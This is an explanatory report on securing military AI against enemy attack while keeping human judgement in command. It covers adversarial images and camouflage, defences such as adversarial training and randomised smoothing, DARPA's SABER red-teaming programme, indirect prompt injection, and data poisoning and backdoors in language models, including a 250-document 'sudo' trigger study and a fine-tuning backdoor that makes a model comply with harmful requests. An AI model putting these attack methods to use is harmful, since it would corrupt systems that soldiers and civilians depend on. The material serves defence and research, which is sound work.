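# Protecting Military AI from Hacking While Keeping Human Judgement in Command

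## Military AI systems, how they can be attacked, and where people stand in them

Military artificial intelligence is software that does military work that once required a trained person, such as identifying a vehicle in a camera image, sorting intelligence reports, proposing targets, or steering an aircraft that has lost contact with its pilot. Most of it uses machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following instructions written by engineers. Its use has grown quickly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used AI to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran.

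An enemy has an interest in making a military AI system misread its inputs, learn the wrong thing or stop working. Armed forces respond by hardening the system, which means making it more difficult to deceive, corrupt or break into, or limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. They also keep people in command of it, partly for legal and moral reasons and partly because they believe an experienced officer notices and weighs things that a machine does not.

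Whether a force can have AI that withstands enemy attack and still keep human judgement in charge of it involves three questions: whether and how far these systems can be hardened, whether people really hold an advantage over them, and whether the two aims conflict. A supervisor may catch the mistake when an enemy deceives a machine, but the supervisor needs a working link, enough time and an accurate picture of the situation, and an enemy can attack all of these.

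### Four kinds of system

Target recognition software runs aboard the drone or missile itself. It compares what the weapon's sensor picks up with the kinds of object it has learned, and can keep the weapon aimed at a match. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts automatic target recognition and navigation assistance among the functions already routine in Ukraine, where drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. These functions are attractive largely because the control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection through which a person directs an uncrewed vehicle, is vulnerable. When an enemy cuts it, most drones crash or drift off course. Russia's V2U drone comes closest to operating without a link, but how close is unclear. CSIS describes it as fully autonomous, yet also says that nobody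 has fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission alone, from planning the route to choosing how to strike.

A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or plans, and a person decides. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources into a common picture and helps staff find and rank targets. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a program of record, giving it a formal, lasting place among Pentagon programmes. CSIS describes Maven as in effect the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect all the services' sensors and weapons, but its analysts think that role may be too large for the system. Its designers built it for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions, keeping aircraft out of each other's way or directing thousands of drones at once.

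Central Command used Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic, through Maven to produce its 1,000 targets, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. But the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits the company tried to enforce on Claude's use, and on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A US appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *A new performance evaluation metric, and long-range delivery drones* (2026), so Maven may have stopped using Claude.

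General language-model assistants answer questions, summarise documents and write text or code. Pentagon programmers use them, and since 8 September 2026 they have been subject to the rules described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, classes AI-written code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-made change to functions that are critical to security or safety, and developers may not put non-public material into an AI tool unless the tool runs on the department's own systems and has the department's approval. These assistants are hard to test. Kane and Chaudhry contrast them with the narrow AI that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which does one task and stays fixed; a generative model does many tasks and keeps changing, so a single round of tests before fielding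 soon goes out of date. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 nevertheless requires the department to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release.

Software agents can also defend networks. An agent, as the term is now used, is a language model that can browse, run commands on a computer and act on the results. On a military network, it would hunt for intruders and repair weak points faster than a human team could. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested part of this idea in its public AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Rival systems found and patched software flaws without human help, but the contest did not involve a fielded defence. An agent on a live network would also need wide permissions to do its job, and an intruder who took control of it would gain those permissions.

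### How a learned model differs from written rules

In a rule-based program, a programmer writes out each condition. An air-defence program might, for example, alert the operator whenever an object flies faster than a set speed and does not answer an identification signal. Another programmer can read that rule, test it at its boundary and correct the line that is wrong. A learned model has no such line to correct, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts these parameters to reduce a measure of error, called the loss, on examples such as images labelled "tank" or "truck". The deployed model then applies the parameters to new images. It relies on statistical regularities in the examples, and some of these, such as the kind of ground the tanks stood on, may have nothing to do with tanks. An enemy can therefore tamper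 with the examples or exploit the regularities, as well as attack the code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) points out that cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, while no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new method of attack may defeat them.

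### The kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the current edition, AI 100-2, in March 2025. They sort attacks by the attacker's purpose, which may be to stop a system from working (availability), make it produce wrong outputs (integrity), extract information it should keep secret (privacy) or, with generative models, get around the limits on its use (misuse). They also sort attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model and its training data in full, while a black-box attacker can at most send the model queries and see its answers. Black-box attacks are more practical, but white-box attacks are a harder test of a defence. They include adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows which defence is in use. Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know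 about it gives little evidence that it works.

An adversarial input is an image, signal or text deliberately altered so that a trained model produces a wrong output. NIST calls this evasion. The attacker only needs to influence what reaches the model, not how it is trained, and a person may not notice the change. In the best-known civilian cases, a vision system classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. NIST's taxonomy also counts radar and infrared pictures as images, and weapons rely heavily on both.

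In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or crafted material in the data a model learns from or draws on. This can worsen the model's performance overall or cause errors on a few chosen cases. The first published examples targeted network defences. One in 2006 attacked a program that wrote signatures for computer worms, and another in 2008 attacked a spam filter.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker who plants one through poisoned data must first tamper with the training data and later present the trigger to the model. In between, the model can pass ordinary tests. Attackers can also plant backdoors by altering source code or tampering with ready-made models, which matters to any force that buys its models from outside.

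In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or a captured document, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and distinguishes it from direct prompting, where the attacker is the user and types the instructions. A recogniser that only names objects takes no instructions, so it cannot be attacked this way. Maven became vulnerable to this attack when a language model was added to it.

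Model theft, or model extraction, recovers a model's parameters or design, often through repeated queries. An enemy that captures a drone intact might be able to extract the model from it without those queries. Whoever holds a copy can also take their time preparing white-box attacks and test them unobserved.

Ordinary intrusion means breaking into the computers, networks and accounts around the model, for example with a stolen password or through an unpatched program. The intruder does not need to know anything about machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave these attacks to older cybersecurity taxonomies, but note that many AI systems are vulnerable both to them and to attacks on the machine learning itself.

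Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Neither has an entry in NIST's index of attacks. Both target the signals the whole system depends on for navigation or its control link, not the model. An army that treated NIST's index as a complete list of threats would miss the attack that brings down most drones.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military systems to have the same weaknesses as any other AI system. This seems right as a starting assumption, because the learning methods are the same and some of the models are commercial products, although it remains an expectation rather than a measured result. An enemy will usually find it harder to query a classified model than a public chatbot, but a state can spend far more on an attack than a university laboratory can.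 The Forge, an Australian defence journal, describes hypothetical attacks in each service: a poisoned sonar classifier confuses friendly ships with hostile ones, evasion misleads a radar, and supplies go to the wrong place at a critical moment.

### Errors that no enemy caused

Models can produce wrong outputs without being attacked, because of thin training data, bad design or a scene unlike anything in their training examples, so a wrong output is not evidence of an attack. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws of this kind from their taxonomy. Language models often fail in this way. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark for invented facts, on which leading models that were not under attack gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and made up details about nonexistent things up to 94 percent of the time. Newer models may do better.

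An operator may be unable to tell an accidental error from an attack. If the screen marks a bus as a missile launcher, the model may have blundered, or someone may have put a misleading pattern on the roof. The remedy depends on the cause. More varied data and longer trials reduce accidental error, and a test on typical scenes measures the improvement fairly well. A high average score on such a test is a poor guide to how the model will perform against an enemy, who looks for an input on which it fails and presents that input repeatedly. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs when chance or an enemy alters its inputs. Because the term covers both cases, a claim of robustness means little unless the reader knows which one the model's makers tested.

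The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, lists enemy cyber attacks as a cause of failure alongside human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding errors. Grouping them makes sense for a commander, who must answer for an unintended strike whatever caused it.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe a person's role in these systems in relation to the loop, the cycle in which a system detects something, selects a response and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles unless an officer stops it. With a human out of the loop, people decide where and when to switch the system on, but nobody approves or supervises its actions after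 that.

Most drone strikes in Ukraine still have people in the loop. CSIS counts three to six people for one small drone against one target, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. CSIS regards this as a brutal use of manpower and expects people to move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

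The terms describe a procedure but don't specify how much thought goes into it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds across the whole headquarters. Many officers share that load, and an officer may well approve each strike, but approval can mean an hour with the evidence or a single click. With decision support, the person who approves a target is also choosing from what the software has put forward. The Forge describes a human in the loop as one of the primary and effective protections against deceived AI, but acknowledges that human checks reduce the speed for which forces buy these systems.

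### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first signed in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the governing text in the United States. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision kept this definition from 2012. The directive also recognises semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, which correspond roughly to a human in the loop and on the loop, respectively. According to Just Security, people routinely confuse these categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when a force deploys such a weapon.

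The directive's best-known clause requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves officials to decide how much judgement is appropriate for a given weapon, and does not require a person in the loop for every strike. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the directive sets requirements but prohibits no particular weapon system. Some of those requirements concern hardening as well as judgement. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the US agency for satellite imagery and maps, quotes the directive's demand for rigorous verification of hardware and software and for realistic operational tests, and argues that the Pentagon should hold commercial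 language models to the same standard. Human Rights Watch finds the directive too weak because it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations, and because it lets officials waive their own reviews.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive again within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a summary by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti of Washington Post reporting on United Nations talks in early September, cites the 2023 version. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text since then.

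CSIS and Just Security disagree about what the revision should change. CSIS argues that officials take "weapon system" to mean something that flies or explodes, while target selection is moving into the software that commands such things. It would extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security wants tighter definitions but no overhaul. Under the narrow reading, a system like Maven that proposes targets to a person is not a weapon, and the clause on human judgment covers the missile but does not clearly cover the software that put the target on the list.

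Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Congress had not enacted the bill by mid-November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and it expires if the two chambers fail to agree by 3 January 2027. At the United Nations talks in Geneva, however, American and Russian diplomats removed from a draft agreement a requirement that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, Fakti reports. The draft is not yet binding, and the delegations were to meet again in November to discuss whether it should lead to a treaty.

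## Protecting target recognition from deceptive images and signals

A target recogniser receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. An enemy can alter those numbers by breaking into the data feed or, more simply, by painting the target. The earliest laboratory attacks changed every number by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a very simple model shows why they worked.

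### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's 10,000 brightness values, which range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), by a learned weight, and reports a tank if the sum is above zero. The weights average 0.02 in size, some positive and some negative. A photograph of a tank scores +1.5. An attacker who knows the weights changes every brightness value by 0.01, lowering it where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by an average of only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2. The score drops to −0.5, and the model no longer reports a tank.

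Random noise of the same size as a deliberate alteration typically shifts the score by only about 0.02, because the random changes to each value mostly cancel out. A recogniser can therefore pass every trial in dust, rain and poor light and still fail on an image that an enemy has altered far less visibly. Similarly, players who searched for rare weaknesses have beaten Go programs that are stronger than any human.

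Real recognisers are neural networks, but when the change to the image is small, they behave much like a simple weighted sum. The gradient, which measures how much the model's error grows as each input value rises slightly, then serves as the weights. An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute the gradient exactly. One who doesn't can train a substitute and prepare an image to fool it, and that image often fools the real model too.

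In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. The study was for RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs in ten classes, until it classified 73 percent of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked it five times, each time assuming that the attacker knew something different.

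| What the attacker has | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|
| The model itself, with all its parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

The best-informed attack left the network slightly less accurate than random guessing, which would be right 10 percent of the time with ten classes. Keeping everything secret from the attacker raised accuracy by only ten percentage points. When the researchers blurred the least-informed attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, the network's accuracy rose from 18 to 20 percent. They warn that results vary from model to model, and theirs was a simple network with no defences. They also fed the altered images straight into the network, which an enemy outside the computer system cannot do.

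### Patches, camouflage and decoys

An enemy facing a drone's camera can usually change only the scene in front of it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker is limited to paint, stickers and reflective surfaces, because an intruder who could edit pixels inside a military network could also do more destructive things there.

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker computes to mislead a model and then prints on a sticker or board. It covers only part of the image, but it can change that part as much as ink and paint allow. Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that led a vision program to classify it as a rifle. Outdoors, the pattern also has to work despite distance, slanting views, shadow, mud and motion blur. One group designed a sweater whose swirling colours make detection software miss the wearer in controlled settings, but it is generally ineffective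 against real surveillance.

Ordinary camouflage needs no computation or knowledge of the recognition model. In 2023, satellite photographs showed tyres laid across the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base some 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukraine had attacked the base with long-range drones and was also acquiring cruise missiles with imaging infrared seekers, which compare the infrared image with a stored library of targets. These seekers emit nothing and need no radio link, so an enemy cannot jam them in the usual way.

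The best public evidence for why Russia puts tyres on its aircraft comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. In CSIS's public discussion *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she said that tyres on an aircraft's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as official confirmation of the Russian tactic, though the words it quotes do not mention Russia. Even if she meant Russia, she was an American official interpreting Russia's intentions, and she did not describe a missile that missed because of tyres. An earlier War Zone article, *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, described the tyres' effectiveness as unknown.

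If the tyres do work against a trained model, it is probably because few of its training images showed aircraft covered in tyres. This differs from a computed patch, which exploits the model's parameters. Adding examples to the training data can close the gap, but only for a while. Moore wanted military users to be able to label new images themselves and have the model retrained. If that took six months, she said, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect engineers to need days or weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to install it, and they say that protecting a model against one known example is often trivial. They compare the contest to the radar war of the 1940s, in which the advantage went to the side that first recognised that a device had been defeated and replaced it. Their estimate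 does not include the time needed to notice an attack, and they concede that noticing one may depend on luck.

A decoy, by contrast, is meant to make the recogniser report a target where there is none. Russia has painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles away from the real aircraft. Better decoys imitate heat, radar reflections and routine activity as well as shape, and can fool people too. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said an inflatable F-35 would not be enough, because an enemy's algorithms would discount it immediately.

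### Adversarial training

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of over 300 publications, rate adversarial training as still the most effective defence for vision models. It builds the attack into the training. For each training image, the algorithm first searches for the small change that raises the model's error most. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered image. In symbols, the aim is to find

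min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and f_θ is the model with parameters θ. L is the loss, which measures the model's error. δ is the change to the image, and ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses δ within that limit to make the loss as large as possible. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses θ to make the average of that worst-case loss as small as possible, where E is the average over the training examples.

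In the tank model, the sizes of the 10,000 weights add up to 200, so an attack that changes each input value by 0.01 can lower the score by 0.01 × 200 = 2. To keep the attacked tank's score above zero, adversarial training has to raise its clean score above 2 or bring the total size of the weights below 150. Smaller weights make the model rely less on faint cues. Many of these cues are real evidence, which is one reason adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. It also takes more computing, because the inner search repeats for every batch of images. With ten search steps, each update takes roughly eleven passes through the network instead of one.

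RobustBench, a public leaderboard, gives an idea of what the method can achieve. In 2024 its best entry for CIFAR-10 correctly classified over 90 percent of unaltered images, and about 75 percent when a standard set of strong attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best figure under attack was about 60 percent, with changes half as large. Models trained in the ordinary way score close to zero on both tests. Newer entries may do better, but after years of work even these leading models misclassified at least one attacked image in four.

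The leaderboard measures classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. An aerial detector also has to find a vehicle a few pixels across in a wide scene. Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision, which reflects missed objects and false alarms as well as wrong names. A classifier's robust accuracy is therefore no substitute for measuring the robustness of a drone's detector.

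The bigger limitation is that the training prepares a model only for changes of the kind its engineers chose and within the size limit they set, ε. A patch or a row of tyres exceeds that limit. Engineers can train on patches too, but they have to guess which patches the enemy will use. Jiang and colleagues describe a persistent gap in generalisation, in which defences tuned to fixed attacks often deteriorate against new ones. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report on how the US Air Force tests AI, offers a partial remedy. A red team, a group that plays the enemy, would look for a system's particular weaknesses, and engineers would then train the model against what the team found.

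### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that the model puts in the leading class and pB the share that it puts in the runner-up. Then no change to the image smaller than R can alter the answer, where

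R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance along the bell curve, in standard deviations. The formula measures the size of a change by squaring the change to each value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

An attacker who alters the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof relies on the fact that if this shift is small compared with σ, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change much. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. At exactly that distance, the worst possible attack lowers the leading class's share of the vote from 90 percent to 50 and raises the runner-up's from 10 percent to 50, which is a tie.

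The guaranteed radius of 0.64 covers only very small changes to a whole image, and it does not cover a strong change to a small patch. A colour image of 224 × 224 points contains 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee holds only up to a change of 0.64 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0017 in each, or about 0.4 of a brightness level out of 255. A patch of 50 × 50 points covers only 5 percent of the image, but if it alters each of its 7,500 values by half the full range, the change measures 0.5 × √7,500 ≈ 43, almost 70 times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee covers a change of half the full range to only one value, which is one colour at one point.

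More noise would widen the radius, but at σ = 0.5 the noise's standard deviation is already half the brightness range, which hides fine detail. The vote is also slow, because measuring pA and pB with confidence requires a great many noisy copies, and a small drone closing on a target lacks the time and computing power for this. The proof also covers only whether the classification is stable, so if the model confidently classifies a bus as a missile launcher, smoothing certifies the mistake. Researchers have devised separate guarantees for patches, typically by covering parts of the image in turn and checking whether the classification changes, but these too depend on an assumed maximum patch size.

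### Checking one sensor against another

A pattern that misleads a camera may not affect a radar. Zhang and colleagues built their military scenario around this difference. One side searches for an important enemy asset using cameras, synthetic aperture radar (which makes images from radar echoes), and receivers that intercept radio signals. A fusion system combines the sensors' reports. The researchers conclude that combining data across sensors, sampling rates and image resolutions can further reduce the risk from adversarial attacks.

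How much using several sensors helps depends on the rule for combining their detections. Suppose that each of three sensors misses a real target 20 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If one detection is enough to report a target, the system misses only 0.8 percent of targets (0.2³), but false alarms rise to about 14 percent. If all three must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the system misses 49 percent of targets. The first rule therefore makes it harder to hide targets but easier to flood the system with decoys, and the second does the opposite. An enemy who works out which rule is in use will choose the easier method.

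The errors are rarely independent either. A metal roof hides a launcher from both cameras and radar, and switching off the launcher's radio hides it from the third sensor. Many weapons also have too few sensors for the method, and the small drones that depend most on automatic recognition are the least able to use it. For its own tests, DARPA plans to use a ground vehicle with optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and a vegetation index, and a drone with only an optical camera and perhaps a thermal one.

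### Detecting suspect inputs and abstaining

A system can also look for signs that an input is suspect and decline to classify it. Some detectors search for unusual patterns inside the network as it processes an image. A related method, purification, tries to remove the added pattern before the image reaches the recogniser, for example with a generative model. However, the National Academies report finds that AI models cannot reliably detect that an input lies outside their training data. For example, a model with no training images from freezing weather will still classify images of snow, and its output may not indicate that the classification is unreliable.

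A detector's false alarms also matter. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of altered images and 2 percent of clean ones, and that one image in 1,000 is altered. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 95 of the 100 altered ones and 1,998 clean ones. Fewer than 5 percent of its warnings are correct, so staff who check them all will mostly be reviewing clean images.

The value of abstention depends on what happens next. In an intelligence centre, the suspect image can go to an analyst. A drone without a control link can't refer the image to anyone, so it can only break off or carry on. Breaking off may well protect a bus that resembles a launcher. But it also protects a bomber covered in tyres, and an enemy trying to hide that bomber may be equally satisfied whether the missile misclassifies it or abandons the attack. The National Academies report recommends monitors that check a model's performance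 while it runs. These would help to reveal a sustained attack, but may detect a problem too late for a weapon that makes only one decision.

All these methods look better against an attacker who ignores them. An adaptive attacker searches for an image that fools both the detector and the recognition model. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and three co-authors designed a separate attack for each of thirteen defences recently presented at leading conferences. They got around all thirteen, although the inventors had tried to test against adaptive attacks. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues still described many defences as brittle under such attacks. Adversarial training has held up better than most because engineers train and test the model against strong attacks from the start. A smoothing guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, but neither method covers a change larger than its stated limit.

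### How practical these attacks are in war

Weak defences matter less when attacks are hard to carry out, and Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers imply. As well as testing on a computer, they flew a drone over printed patches to study the practical obstacles. An enemy would need to know a good deal about the target model and get a pattern in front of its sensors in a usable form. Ordinary concealment and other methods the study calls nonadversarial are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide things.

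The tyres fit that argument well. If the Russians could confuse a missile's seeker with old tyres, they didn't need a computed pattern. But the finding is reassuring only to someone who was worried about computed patterns, because a missile fooled by a crude method still misses the aircraft.

The study's scope was also narrow. It covered hiding targets but left decoys for later work, though decoys can overwhelm the staff who check detections. In its scenario, people review only what the software has detected, so nobody looks at a target that the software missed. The scenario also involved a large intelligence system with several sensors and a well-guarded model. Drones that carry recognition software regularly crash or are captured, and an enemy who extracts the model from one gains the knowledge that the study assumed was hard to obtain. Even without that knowledge, the study's own toy attack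 reduced accuracy to 18 percent.

The National Academies report describes access through ordinary computer intrusion as the most likely source of risk to an AI system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker can get in. Neither rules out physical deception, which requires no access. The Academies report lists camouflage, concealment and deception as attacks that remain possible despite strong cyber defences.

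RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a summary of research that its European arm published in September 2026 for the British Foreign Office, draws on five scenarios. It suggests that adversarial attacks may shift the balance in favour of the offence, and that states may misjudge each other because they cannot tell an attack from a malfunction. These are reasoned possibilities about crises, not measurements, and they don't overturn the 2022 finding that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects are difficult to design and deploy.

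### SABER

DARPA launched its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in 2025 because it thought existing evidence could not settle how secure AI systems are on the battlefield. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA agrees with Zhang and colleagues that laboratory results are a poor guide to war, but it draws a more cautious conclusion. Its *SABER* page says that the security risks of AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

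*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out a plan for a programme that will mainly attack AI systems rather than build new defences. SABER is to create a model red team to test ground and air systems that the armed forces might deploy within one to three years. The team is to combine physical deception, adversarial AI, cyber attack and electronic warfare. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, says nobody has yet joined these into a single method for testing AI. An attack may begin with an intrusion or a false signal, but it counts only if it affects the AI, so merely jamming a drone's radio does not qualify.

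In the first series of exercises, a self-driving ground vehicle has to cross difficult terrain while the red team tries to reduce its average speed by corrupting its perception. In the second, a small helicopter-type drone has to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission while the red team tries to make it fail. The drone carries AI so that it can continue when an enemy jams its control link, and the exercise will test whether that AI gives the enemy another way to attack it. Each series lasts nine months and includes four experiments of at least seven days each, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

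Bastian's plan scores the red team by

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T is the time needed to prepare the attack and C is its cost, both on a normalised scale. The three weights θ add up to one. R here is unrelated to the radius in smoothing. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 10 metres a second to 4, so that P = 0.4, and that T and C are both 0.5. With equal weights, R is about 2.14. If the team then prepares the same attack in half the time, R rises by 22 percent to 2.61, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The programme's target for the third experiment is 20 percent above the first. A red team could reach it without doing any more damage, so P will be the figure to check when results appear.

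The contracts are small by Pentagon standards. According to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), BAE Systems received one worth $3,888,370 on 1 February 2026, and the research was too uncertain for a fixed price. Lockheed Martin's is worth up to $4,699,075 and runs until 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which also records that the competition drew 51 bids. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a third contract, worth $4 million over two years, to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Together the three are worth about $12.6 million.

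DARPA has not yet announced any results. The work began only in 2026, and Bastian's plan has an open part and a classified part, so the most useful findings, such as which attacks stopped which vehicle, may never become public.

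## Protecting training data and language models from planted content

When an enemy puts tyres on a bomber's wings to fool an image recogniser, the usual response is to retrain the recogniser. But a recogniser retrained on pictures from the front learns partly from scenes the enemy arranged, which gives the enemy another way to manipulate it. Language models are even more exposed, because their makers train them largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and users then give them documents of unknown origin to read.

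### How poisoned data becomes a backdoor

An enemy agent working for a contractor that labels photographs for a target recogniser could add 200 pictures of tanks with a white triangle on the turret, all labelled "truck". The easiest way for the model to match these labels would be to treat the triangle as strong evidence of a truck. No genuine photograph shows the triangle, so no other training example would contradict this association. The model would still recognise plain tanks and pass its tests, but an enemy crew could make it report a truck by painting a white triangle on their tank's turret.

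A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. For each training document, the algorithm tries to reduce

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. If planted documents always follow a rare phrase with a certain kind of text, the algorithm can reduce L by raising the probability of that text after that phrase. Clean documents rarely contain the phrase, so even billions of them may exert little pull in the other direction.

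### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly and Rando's team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI).

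The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

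Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The trigger was the word "sudo", according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. On many computers, this word precedes a command that needs an administrator's rights. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They chose this behaviour, which is harmless in itself, because they could measure it without further training. They measured it using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a reader would have to choose between at each step. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken.

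The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

In another experiment, the team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

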